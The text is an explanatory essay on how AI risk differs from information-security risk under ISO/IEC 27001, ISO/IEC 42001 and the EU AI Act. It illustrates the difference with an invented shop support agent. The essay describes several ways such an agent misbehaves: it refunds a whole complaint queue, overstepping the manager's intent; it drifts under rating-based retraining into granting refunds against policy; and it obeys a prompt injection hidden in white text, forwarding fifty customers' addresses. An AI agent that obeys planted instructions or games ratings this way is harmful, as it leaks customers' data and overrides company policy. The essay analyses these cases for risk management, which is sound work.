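# What counts as AI risk, and how it differs from information-security risk

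## What a risk owner has to sort, and why the category matters

AI risk is a loose name for what can go wrong when people build or use artificial intelligence. Information-security risk is narrower, covering only risk to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, whatever technology holds it. The two overlap because AI systems handle information and attackers target them like any other software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a standard that organisations can use to manage each: ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and, since 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. In the European Union, the AI Act adds legal duties. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that schools of thought differ on what counts as AI risk. They cite a study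 by MIT FutureTech, a research group, that collected 1,725 risks from at least 74 frameworks.

An invented example makes the sorting problem concrete. An online shop sells heaters and other household appliances. Its support agent is a piece of software that reads customers' email, looks up orders, writes replies and issues refunds of up to £200. Customers rate each reply, and once a month the company retrains the agent on the ratings. Here is one hazard of each kind that a risk owner might have to place:

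- Unsafe action: a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog of complaints. It refunds every order in the queue, including those whose buyers had only asked for a delivery date. Nobody attacked it, and it used only access that the company had given it.
- Prompt injection: an email that looks like a complaint contains a line in white text on a white background, instructing the agent to forward fifty customers' addresses to an outside account. The agent forwards them.
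- Model error: a customer asks whether a heater can run off an extension lead. The manual forbids it, and the agent replies that it is fine.
- Drift from a learning loop: customers give five stars to refunds and one star to refusals. After some months of retraining, the agent grants refunds that company policy excludes.
- Third-party impact: in its replies the agent blames a run of late parcels on a courier, by name. The courier works for another firm, has never used the agent, and loses shifts over it.

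These headings overlap. Unsafe action, prompt injection, model error and drift are causes, while third-party impact is about who gets hurt, so the courier's lost shifts may well belong under model error too. MIT's researchers had the same problem and, as Golpayegani and colleagues describe, built two taxonomies, one by the source of a risk and one by its consequences.

### Model, prompt, agent, retraining

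A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. A training process sets those numbers from examples, and no programmer writes the rules by hand. A language model takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece, according to what its training made likely. The heater mistake is awkward to fix because the agent has no line of code permitting extension leads that a programmer could delete.

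The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. For the support agent, it includes the company's standing instructions, the customer's email and the order record. Prompt injection exploits the fact that the instructions and the email both reach the model as text.

An AI agent is a model with tools attached. When the model's output contains a request in the right format (refund order 1182, £40), the surrounding software carries it out and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the task is finished. An agent's mistaken refund request therefore goes straight to the payment system, whereas a mistake by a chatbot without tools has no effect until a person acts on it.

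Retraining runs the training process again on new examples, which changes the model's numbers. In the shop's case, it makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. The company may have tested the agent carefully in January, but by April it has a different model under the same name. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2024) reproduces unchanged, lists continuous learning among the features of AI that need special consideration.

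### Hazard, threat, harm and risk

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO 31073, ISO's general vocabulary of risk management. It defines a hazard as a source of potential harm, and a threat as a potential source of danger, harm or some other undesirable outcome. A note adds that with a threat, loss is likely and one has relatively little control over it. The two definitions are close, but security practice uses "threat" more specifically. In the guidance standard ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a threat exploits a vulnerability of an information asset and so harms an organisation. The white-text email is a threat in this sense, and the agent's tendency to follow its instructions is the vulnerability. A threat doesn't require malicious intent, because the same guidance allows for unintentional human sources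 of risk.

ISO 31073 uses the word "harm" without defining it. *Risk, Hazard and Harm*, a practitioner's blog post, gives the safety engineer's short definition, which is injury or damage. For AI systems, the word must also cover lost wages and leaked addresses, and the AI Act's concerns extend to infringements of fundamental rights.

"Risk" has two definitions. ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad, so it includes the possibility that the support agent settles complaints faster than planned. Safety engineers use the word only for harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm.

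The word "objectives" probably matters more to a risk owner than the good-or-bad clause, which gets most of the attention. Suppose that in 10,000 replies the agent grants 200 refunds of £30 against policy and gives one customer dangerous advice about a heater. The refunds cost £6,000, and a company whose stated objectives are all financial may well rank them first. Under the safety definition, the heater advice can rank first despite its probability of one in 10,000, because it could cause a fire. OPSS, the United Kingdom's product-safety regulator, describes a severity scale that does not include money and runs from effects that first aid can treat to lasting damage to health or death.

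The safety definition covers the courier's loss if "harm" includes lost wages, no matter who suffers the harm. Under the ISO definition, his loss counts only if it affects an objective the company holds. ISO 31073 allows for such an objective, since its "interested parties" include anyone a decision affects, and a note connects objectives to their needs. But someone at the company still has to think of the courier and write the objective down.

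ISO defines a risk owner as the person or body with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. A security analyst who must answer for the agent's behaviour but cannot restrict its refunds or switch it off is therefore not a risk owner, even if the analyst's name is in the risk register (the organisation's record of each risk, its owner, its level and its treatment).

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

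Confidentiality and availability are two of the three properties that information security protects. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2018), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 27000, defines confidentiality as keeping information from unauthorised people, entities or processes. The shop loses confidentiality when the agent forwards fifty addresses to a stranger. Availability means that an authorised party can reach and use the information on demand. The shop loses availability if a flood of junk email ties up the order database and staff cannot open a customer's record.

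AI risk and security risk are easiest to confuse when the issue is integrity. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. An intruder who changes the bank account number on a pending refund has clearly damaged integrity. Packt's *Foundations, Standards, and Principles of Information Security*, a textbook that refers to ISO/IEC 27000, instead defines integrity as the accuracy and completeness of information.

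If the agent, which is authorised to edit order records, notes that a customer confirmed delivery when the customer did not, the record is inaccurate, so integrity has been lost on the textbook's wording. The agent's authority to write there looks like a weak objection on the American wording, because Cawthra and colleagues count honest mistakes among the reasons organisations need to watch for integrity events. A model error that ends up in a company record is therefore a reasonable candidate for the security register. The heater advice is a poor candidate, because the manual is intact, nobody has leaked or altered anything, and the only false statement is in a reply to a customer.

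The risk assessment in ISO/IEC 27001 covers only confidentiality, integrity and availability. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC 42001 repeats ISO's definition of information security, which is based on those three properties, and adds that others, including reliability, "can also be involved". That could be read to make every unreliable model a security risk, but it appears only in a note.

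The official wording has become harder to look up. ISO/IEC 27001 takes its terms from ISO/IEC 27000 without specifying an edition, so the latest one applies. That is now *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2026), whose foreword describes it as "no longer a terminology document". According to the specialist commentary *ISO/IEC 27000* (IsecT, 2026), the new edition defines only a dozen terms, and the older definitions remain in ISO's and the IEC's online databases.

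### What an ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment looks for

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023) sets out the procedure in the international text. An organisation first sets its criteria, including the level of risk it will accept. It then identifies how the information covered by its management system could lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, and in the same step it must identify the risk owners. Next it assesses the consequences and realistic likelihood of each risk, derives a risk level, compares it with the criteria and decides what to treat first. The process must give consistent and comparable results when repeated.

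In the treatment step that follows, the organisation chooses its controls and checks them against Annex A, a reference list, to make sure it has overlooked nothing necessary. It must justify leaving out any control on the list, and it may add its own. The risk owners then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment.

All this works well for the white-text email. The risk is a loss of confidentiality. The head of customer support can own it because they have the authority to restrict where the agent sends mail. Attackers can try again with almost no effort, so it is hard to call the likelihood low. The company limits outgoing messages to the address on the order, and the head of support accepts the chance that some other trick gets through.

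In the drift towards refunds, by contrast, no information leaks, the database stays up, each refund record is accurate, and the agent had permission to make every payment. A competent assessor could follow the procedure exactly and find nothing, while the company goes on losing money. An organisation must repeat its assessment when significant changes occur, and a monthly retraining might qualify, but the assessor would still be looking for losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

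### What follows from the label

Someone has to decide which assessment each hazard goes through, and that choice has practical effects. ISO built its management standards on a common structure so that an organisation can run a single system for several of them, and a small company may reasonably keep one register for everything. But the questions to be assessed remain separate even when the lists are combined.

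The first question is who owns the risk. An ISO/IEC 27001 assessment assigns an owner to each risk it identifies, so a hazard it misses gets no owner there. If the company has no other process for assigning owners, the refund drift has no owner until the finance department notices it.

Tests and controls differ as well. Suppose the company files prompt injection under model error and measures the agent on 10,000 ordinary emails. A score of 99.9 per cent says little about safety, because an attacker does not send ordinary emails. He looks for the one that works and sends it as often as he likes. The reverse mistake is to hire intruders to test for drift. They may find every door locked while the agent gives money away through the front one. For the support agent, a sensible first allocation might look like this:

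| Hazard | A test that could reveal it | A control that could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Vague orders in a copy of the shop with fake money | A daily cap on total refunds |
| Prompt injection | Hostile emails from hired specialists | Outgoing mail only to the address on the order |
| Model error | Questions with known answers from the manuals | Fixed wording for safety questions |
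| Drift from a learning loop | The same set of emails after every retraining | Human approval before a new version goes live |
| Third-party impact | A study of whom the replies affect besides customers | A rule against naming individuals |

Some of these controls help with more than one hazard; the refund cap, for example, would also slow the drift. But a company that had bought only the security controls would have nothing to stop the heater advice.

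Whether a risk is classed as AI or information security also determines who may accept what remains of it after treatment. Under ISO/IEC 27001 that is the risk owner, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the decision belongs to "designated management", which may be someone else. The head of support might be the right person to accept a small chance of leaked addresses, but it is less clear that the same person should accept a small chance of a house fire on customers' behalf.

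The category can also affect whom the organisation has to tell when something goes wrong. Annex A in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on keeping in contact with "relevant authorities", but it does not name them or set a deadline. Those details come from law, and a leak of personal data can fall under a different statute, with a different regulator, from an injury that an AI system helped to cause. Annex A also has the organisation assess each security event and decide whether it is a security incident. The heater advice did not leak or alter any information, so a security team could properly close the ticket before anyone had asked whether the organisation needed to tell a product-safety or AI regulator.

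## What ISO/IEC 42001 counts as AI risk

The heater advice, which a security team could properly set aside, does count as a risk under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard provides a procedure for identifying AI risks rather than a list of them, and much of what an organisation finds using that procedure depends on its own objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk very broadly. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it is the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives" found in ISO's general definition. A note to clause 6.1.1 lets each organisation adopt a view of risk that suits its context. The note cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, which uses the safety engineer's definition, as an example, so the shop could use either definition from the last section and still conform.

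ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023, and the wording has not changed since. The European standards body CEN approved it in March 2026 "without any modification", so EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 has the same text. ISO's catalogue lists a generative AI amendment under development for ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary from which ISO/IEC 42001 takes many of its terms. ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of that vocabulary by date, so on a strict reading, new definitions would not carry over automatically.

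### Risks to the organisation's objectives

An organisation first writes its own AI objectives and risk criteria. The criteria must separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation then identifies the risks that would help or hinder its objectives and assesses the potential consequences of each for itself, for individuals and for societies. The remaining steps, from assessing likelihood to ranking the risks, follow the pattern of ISO/IEC 27001.

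This catches the refund drift that a security assessment misses, as long as the shop has an objective that refunds stay within policy.

The order of the steps leaves a gap, however. The company first lists risks to its own objectives, and only then considers how those risks could harm people outside the company. Suppose the shop's only AI objective is to answer every email within an hour. Telling customers that a heater can run off an extension lead would not delay the replies, so an assessor who took the clause literally could leave that advice off the list without considering who it might injure.

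### What the system can do to people

Clause 6.1.4 closes most of that gap by requiring an AI system impact assessment. The assessment covers potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies, not only those that affect the company's objectives. It has to consider deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The heater advice comes under intended use because the agent's job is to answer product questions. A customer asking how to bypass the heater's safety cut-out would be foreseeable misuse.

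Annex B, which gives guidance on each control, suggests considering whether the system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, their physical or psychological well-being, universal human rights, or societies. It also mentions groups that may need particular protection, including children, elderly people and workers. This guidance clearly covers the courier who loses shifts.

The organisation must then consider the results in its risk assessment. This is a weak requirement, because a company can read that its agent might cause a fire, judge this very unlikely and rank it below the risk of slow replies. The company must document both assessments, so there would be a record of that judgement.

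ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42005, is a separate guide to carrying out these assessments. Its topics include thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, the parties a system directly affects, system failures and foreseeable misuse, and a taxonomy of harms and benefits. It is guidance, so a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using it.

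### Treatment, and acceptance without a risk owner

Risk treatment under clause 6.1.3 also works much as it does in ISO/IEC 27001, but with a different Annex A. Most of the annex's 38 controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something. None of them is a daily cap on refunds, so the shop would add that as its own control.

The organisation records all this in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. Under a note to the definition, the statement must also reflect all identified risks, which makes it close to a risk register.

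The standard doesn't define the "designated management" that approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk, and it never uses the term "risk owner". Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it has no step in Clause 6 for identifying risk owners. A control in Annex A does require the organisation to define and allocate AI roles, and the guidance mentions risk management, impact assessment, security and human oversight as areas that may need them. But the shop could meet these requirements by appointing one AI governance manager who signs every treatment plan and has no power over refund limits or the mail server. Like the security analyst in the last section, that person would not be a risk owner in ISO's sense. A company that already names owners for its security risks would benefit from doing the same for its AI risks.

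### Seven sources of risk

Annex C.3 is the closest the standard comes to a catalogue of AI risks. It lists seven risk sources, or things that can give rise to risk. The shop examples are invented.

| Risk source | What Annex C describes | How it might appear in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | A range of situations so broad that performance is uncertain | Customers write about anything, including products the shop doesn't sell |
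| Lack of transparency and explainability | Inability to give interested parties appropriate information | Nobody can tell a customer why the agent refused a refund |
| Level of automation | Effects on safety, fairness or security | Refunds go out before any person sees them |
| Machine learning | Poor data, poor collection of data, data poisoning | The ratings reward generosity |
| System hardware | Defective components, or moving a trained model between systems | The agent replies differently after a move to cheaper servers |
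| System life cycle | Flawed design, inadequate deployment, poor maintenance or decommissioning | An old version still answers one forgotten mailbox |
| Technology readiness | Unknown limits and performance drift in new technology, complacency about mature technology | After a good year, staff stop reading the agent's replies |

These are sources of risk, not categories of harm. "Level of automation" describes a feature of the system, and the result could be a financial loss, an unfair refusal or a fire. One fire could also have several sources, if the agent learned from bad examples, replied without review and worked among staff who had stopped checking. A company that sorted its incidents under these headings would count that fire three times.

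The risk sources in Annex C.3 don't separate accidents from attacks either. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, shares an entry with ordinary data-quality problems. So an assessor can use the annex to think of risks, but not to decide which of them belong to the security team.

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* explains that the companion guidance on risk management is meant for use with ISO 31000, ISO's general risk guidelines. The seven risk sources and eleven possible objectives that ANSI lists from the guidance match those in Annex C.

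### Where the five hazards fall

An unsafe action comes closest to "level of automation". The related guidance, B.9.3, suggests having human reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions, and considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. A reviewer would help with the agent that refunded its whole queue only if they saw the batch before the money left. The guidance is mainly about checking outputs, and it doesn't distinguish between a draft reply, which a reviewer can discard, and a payment, which someone then has to try to recover. The "tooling resources" heading in Annex B covers the tools developers use to build a system, not tools the system itself operates, such as the refund function.

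*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares its risk categories with 18 frameworks and records no match between ISO/IEC 42001 and the risks specific to agents. It attributes this to timing, since the binding frameworks and certifiable standards mostly predate the spread of agents. "No match" seems too harsh because the standard has passages on automation and override, although a risk owner has to infer the agent-specific risks from them.

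The standard also does not name prompt injection. B.6.2.6 has organisations identify AI-specific security threats and gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as examples. Model stealing is copying a model without permission, and model inversion is working out a model's training data from the model itself. All three concern the training data or the model. The white-text email leaves both untouched and arrives as input, so a team that used the examples as a checklist could miss it.

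However, the list is "not limited to" those examples, and prompt injection is clearly a security threat specific to AI. Organisations that apply the standard can add it through their own threat modelling, which means systematically working out how someone could attack a system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists malicious prompt injection under tampering in an example table in its post about threat modelling alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

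The standard covers model error in more detail. Under B.6.2.4, the organisation documents how it will evaluate the system. The criteria can include acceptable error rates, with lower rates for more demanding uses, but the standard gives no figures. B.6.2.6 suggests setting acceptable values by consulting domain experts and considering what interested parties expect compared with existing practice without AI. For the shop, this would mean finding out how often its human staff used to give wrong safety advice, which it may never have measured.

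The guidance mentions one possible measure, the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in a single number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Suppose the shop adds a filter that picks out safety questions and sends them to a person. If it catches 45 safety questions, misses 5 and flags 15 harmless emails, its score is 90/110, or about 0.82. A filter that catches 45, misses 15 and flags 5 harmless emails gets the same score but is far more dangerous. The guidance therefore ties the choice of F1 to an assessment of what false positives and false negatives would do, because an error rate chosen without that assessment is of little use for judging risk.

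B.6.2.6 calls for the organisation to monitor whether systems that keep learning from their own production data and outputs still meet their design goals. The shop's system is one of these. The guidance reserves the word "drift" for a different problem, in which a system's performance declines because the data or the correct answers have changed, even if the system isn't learning. An agent that still quotes last year's returns policy has this problem. The remedy for drift is retraining, which is what caused the shop's trouble with refunds.

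Monitoring against design goals can also miss problems that the goals don't cover. If the shop listed "high customer ratings" as the goal, its monitoring would show steady improvement while the refunds increased.

Between planned intervals, an organisation must repeat its risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but its impact assessment only when they "are proposed to occur". An agent can gradually become more generous without anyone proposing it, and a significant change of this kind would require a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment. The difference may be a drafting accident, and a company with a learning system would be wise to run both assessments whenever behaviour changes.

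### The two meanings of "third party"

Clause 6.1.4 covers harm to outsiders, as do the controls in A.5, which extend the impact assessment over the system's whole life cycle. A.8.3 also requires a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts. The courier is an interested party and could complain through this channel if he knew it existed.

The standard uses "third party" in A.10 to refer to suppliers, partners and others who take part in the AI system's life cycle. The controls there cover dividing responsibilities among them, checking what suppliers provide and understanding what customers need. Similarly, companies often use "third-party risk" to mean the risk that a vendor fails them.

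The confusion could easily cause trouble in the shop because the courier's employer is one of its suppliers. An entry headed "third-party impact: courier" might go to the procurement team, who would check the delivery firm's contract and perhaps ask for its security certificate, but would not fix the courier's shortage of shifts. The heading "Harm to people outside the company" is clumsier, but it would keep the entry from going to procurement by mistake.

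### Security for the whole system

Annex D largely advises against separating AI risk from security risk, and this is the standard's most useful advice on how the two relate. An AI system contains plenty of ordinary technology, and information security also applies to the AI itself because it processes information. The annex recommends managing security, safety, privacy and environmental impact "holistically and not separately for AI and the other components of the system".

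The white-text email, for example, exploits the model, but the simplest control, the limit on outgoing addresses, is in the mail software. An AI team that keeps its list of AI security risks to itself might spend months training the model to ignore hidden instructions while the people who run the mail server never hear of the problem.

Security is also one of the eleven possible objectives in Annex C, along with others such as fairness, safety and robustness. If the shop adopts it, the forwarded addresses are a risk under both clause 6.1.2 and ISO/IEC 27001. A single entry in a shared register can cover both if the assessor works through both sets of questions. ISO/IEC 27090, a further project on security threats to AI systems, is numbered in the information-security family, which is consistent with this overlap.

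Under B.8.4, an organisation can similarly handle AI incidents within its general incident process, but the notification duties for them can differ. The heater ticket could therefore stay in the security team's queue, as long as somebody checked it against the rules for unsafe products before closing it.

### What adopters have done

StackAware, which advises companies on AI security, compliance and privacy, published parts of its own assessment in Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). StackAware's founder wrote it with a principal at Schellman, the company that certified StackAware. Neither had much reason to find fault, but the examples are specific enough to be informative.

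The risk assessment identified cybersecurity risks as well as political bias, copyright infringement and model collapse, the decline of models that train on the output of other models. The impact assessment covered broader effects, including the water used to train a large model, the loss of whole occupations, and the benefit of transcription software for public access to court proceedings. It also listed fraudsters imitating officials' voices as a possible effect of Whisper, which is odd because Whisper turns speech into text.

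StackAware then accepted, avoided, transferred or mitigated its risks:

- It accepted that OpenAI, its supplier, might leak data between customers, as had happened in 2023, because it lacked the leverage to negotiate a separate installation.
- It avoided causing model collapse by not training the underlying model, and accepted the small remaining risk that OpenAI might cause it.
- It transferred some of the risk of copyright litigation to OpenAI through the supplier's indemnity.
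- It mitigated the risk that a model would repeat its sensitive information to other customers by opting out of training wherever possible.

Two of these four, the leak between customers and the repeated information, are losses of confidentiality that would fit just as well in an ISO/IEC 27001 assessment. StackAware's AI register is therefore partly a security register, as one would expect from Annex D.

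In the copyright example, an indemnity protects StackAware if a rights holder sues, but it does not help a writer whose work the model has copied. Under clause 6.1.2, the assessor considers consequences for individuals as well as for the organisation, so if a treatment improves only one of them, the register should show the other as still open.

In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, published on the AI Standards Hub, Adams reports for the British Standards Institution on a wider group of early adopters, but does not say how many. These organisations wanted to control bias, lack of explainability, blind trust in outputs, hallucination (false output presented as fact), unclear ownership of intellectual property, and staff typing commercially sensitive data into tools such as ChatGPT. Only the last is squarely an information-security risk. Hallucination is model error, and blind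 trust lets model errors do damage. The list does not include unsafe actions by agents or prompt injection.

Adopters that already complied with ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, thought updating their existing controls would be enough. That may well be true for leaks, but it isn't for the refund drift unless the update includes testing the agent after each retraining. Few of the organisations had set up monitoring beyond their existing arrangements, and some monitored their AI systems ad hoc. The guidance on learning systems depends almost entirely on monitoring, so these early adopters were probably least prepared for drift.

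### A procedure without a list of risks

Critics object that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves the substance of AI risk to others. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, observes that the meaning of unacceptable or high risk must come from context, contract or law. Galdon Clavell and colleagues go further, arguing that the standard governs whether an organisation has a procedure for impact assessment, not what a model does when tested, and that A.5 requires the assessment without listing categories of risk. They disclose that their employer, Eticas, sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in that gap.

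They are right about the wording of A.5. But the guidance for the same controls, in B.5, lists areas of impact such as fairness, safety and health, financial consequences, accessibility and human rights, along with possible effects on society. B.6.2.4 also has the organisation evaluate the system against documented criteria, which does involve what the model does under test. All this is guidance, which an organisation has to consider when choosing controls but can leave out without justification. The harms taxonomy in ISO/IEC 42005 adds detail and is just as optional.

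Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to set risk criteria suited to its own context, because the same standard has to serve a hospital, a bank, a defence ministry and a shop that sells heaters. An error rate of one in 10,000 might be excellent for delivery dates but intolerable for drug doses, so no committee could set a single limit for both. A complete list of risks would hardly help either, because it would be too long, given how many MIT's researchers had already collected.

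This is a good reason to leave the thresholds open, but a less convincing one for leaving the objectives open too. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't list risks or set tolerances, but it fixes confidentiality, integrity and availability as the properties at stake, so every assessor knows what counts as a loss. ISO/IEC 42001 lists eleven objectives in an annex but doesn't require organisations to adopt any of them. The only firm reference point is the compulsory impact assessment, and the organisation decides how much weight to give the results.

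Two shops could therefore run the same support agent and both be certified, even though one treats dangerous heater advice as unacceptable and the other accepts it in exchange for fast replies. A customer or business partner who wants to know which shop they are dealing with has to ask for the risk criteria and the impact assessment. Under the standard, a company may share the impact assessment "where appropriate", and the company decides when that is.

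## What the EU AI Act counts as AI risk

The EU AI Act, which is binding law throughout the European Union, gives a company much less choice about what its risk assessment protects. The Act's requirements for AI systems protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as safety engineers do, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a missed business objective does not count unless it harms someone.

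Suppose the shop also writes its own program, built on a language model, to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and the program places women below equally qualified men. Under the Act this is clearly a risk, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. It is a risk even though nobody has leaked or altered any information, and the company may have met all its objectives if the warehouse fills its vacancies on time. A leak of the shop's supplier prices would matter for information security, because it is a loss of confidentiality and could cost a lot of money, but it would not count under the Act because it does not threaten anyone's health, safety or rights. A leak of the applicants' CVs would count under both the Act and information security, since people have a right to the protection of their personal data.

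### Which systems have the duties, and from when

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses include safety components in transport, exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts CVs. Systems with limited risk have transparency duties, and the remaining systems have almost no duties.

The ranking program is therefore high-risk. The support agent is not, because answering customers' email isn't on the list, and its main duty is to make clear that customers are dealing with a machine. Yet the agent's heater advice could cause a house fire, while the ranking program might only affect who gets a Saturday job. Dhiman reports a common criticism from legal scholars, that a system's level depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on a list drawn up in advance, and much less on how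 likely or severe the harm is. The list does let companies look up their duties before they build anything. But for a risk owner, "high-risk" is only a legal label, and a system without it isn't necessarily safe.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

- For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
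- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows.

Some high-risk systems are exempt from the duties even after those dates. The duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the cut-off for existing systems moved along with the deadlines. Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the duties also do not apply during development, unless the developer tests the system in real-world conditions. Cars, aircraft and ships mostly stay under their own safety laws.

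### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The provider is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under their own name, so the shop is the provider of its ranking program. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the Omnibus amendments, has four steps:

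1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For the ranking program, discrimination is the obvious one.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manager might use the scores to decide whom to dismiss, although the program learned only from job applications.
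3. Evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after release. Perhaps the program marks down anyone with a gap in employment, and nobody notices until carers complain.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures.

The fourth step refers only to the risks found in the first, so a provider who read it very literally could evaluate the dismissal risk and then do nothing about it. That reading is hard to defend, because paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks found at any step of this process, as far as technically feasible.

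The main limit is in paragraph 3, which restricts Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If most employers in a region used similar ranking programs, the same people might be turned down everywhere. The shop can't prevent that through design, so the risk probably falls outside Article 9. The Act is narrower here than ISO/IEC 42001, whose impact assessment also covers consequences for societies.

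The better reading of paragraph 3 is that it removes from the assessment only risks beyond the provider's influence. A dangerous function is within the provider's influence even if there is no technical fix, because the provider can leave the function out. If the paragraph also removed every danger that nobody knows how to fix, it would exempt the worst systems.

Paragraph 5 also puts the measures in order. Suppose the ranking program can send rejection emails by itself and might take the unsafe action of rejecting every applicant before anyone has checked the list. The provider should first deal with this by design, for example by removing the program's access to email, rather than rely on a warning in the manual. Controls such as human approval come next, for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. Information and, where appropriate, training for the people who use the system come last.

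The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement or by what standard. In practice the provider decides first, and a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, may later disagree. The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. Lawyers disagree about whether the final wording lets a provider take cost into account, for example by declining to add a second human check that would cost £30,000 and prevent two unfair rejections a year.

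Article 9 is stricter about testing, which providers must do before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have already defined. The shop might set a threshold of two percentage points for the difference between the shares of equally qualified men and women shortlisted. If the program then shortlists 31 per cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women, it fails. If the shop could choose the threshold after seeing the results, it could pick six points and the program would pass. Article 9 does not specify a threshold, so the shop still chooses its own.

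### Accuracy, faults and feedback loops in Article 15

Article 15 is the Act's main provision on model error. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no minimum for accuracy, but requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use.

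The provider largely chooses the metric. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the Act's documentation rules that the provider should measure accuracy both overall and for the particular groups the system will be used on. An overall figure can hide lower accuracy for one group. If the ranking program agrees with experienced recruiters on 92.5 per cent of 800 applicants who are native speakers, but on only 80 per cent of 200 who are not, its overall accuracy is still 90 per cent.

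Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can achieve it partly through backups and fail-safe plans. Researchers often measure a model's robustness by testing it twice, once on ordinary data and once on data that they have disturbed:

robustness gap = accuracy on ordinary data − accuracy on disturbed data

A smaller gap means a more robust model, but the gap is of little use without the accuracy figure. If the program scores 92 per cent on clean CVs and 84 per cent on badly scanned ones, its gap is 8 points. A rival that scores 70 and 68 has a gap of only 2 points, so it counts as more robust although it is worse on both kinds of CV.

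Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, the ranking program might learn from how well new recruits perform. It would get performance data only on the people it recommended, so if it wrongly rejected applicants over 50, no later data would correct the error. Nolte and colleagues identify this as selection bias. They also argue that a model that no longer learns can still have a feedback loop, because its outputs change the world around it, and that the general accuracy requirement may cover such cases.

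The support agent's drift towards refunds comes from a similar loop. But the rule covers "possibly biased outputs", and generosity to everyone who complains counts as bias only on a broad reading of the word. Article 15 doesn't apply to the agent anyway, so the Act doesn't require the shop to look for this drift.

### Attacks, and whether prompt injection is one of them

The cybersecurity paragraph, Article 15(5), is about attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists several kinds of attack on AI:

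- Data poisoning could mean planting fake records of excellent employees who all attended one college.
- In model poisoning, the target is a ready-made component that the developer uses in training.
- Adversarial examples, also called model evasion, are inputs designed to make the model err.
- Confidentiality attacks try to extract information about the model or its training data.

The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no settled technical meaning. Nolte and colleagues propose reading it as flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI.

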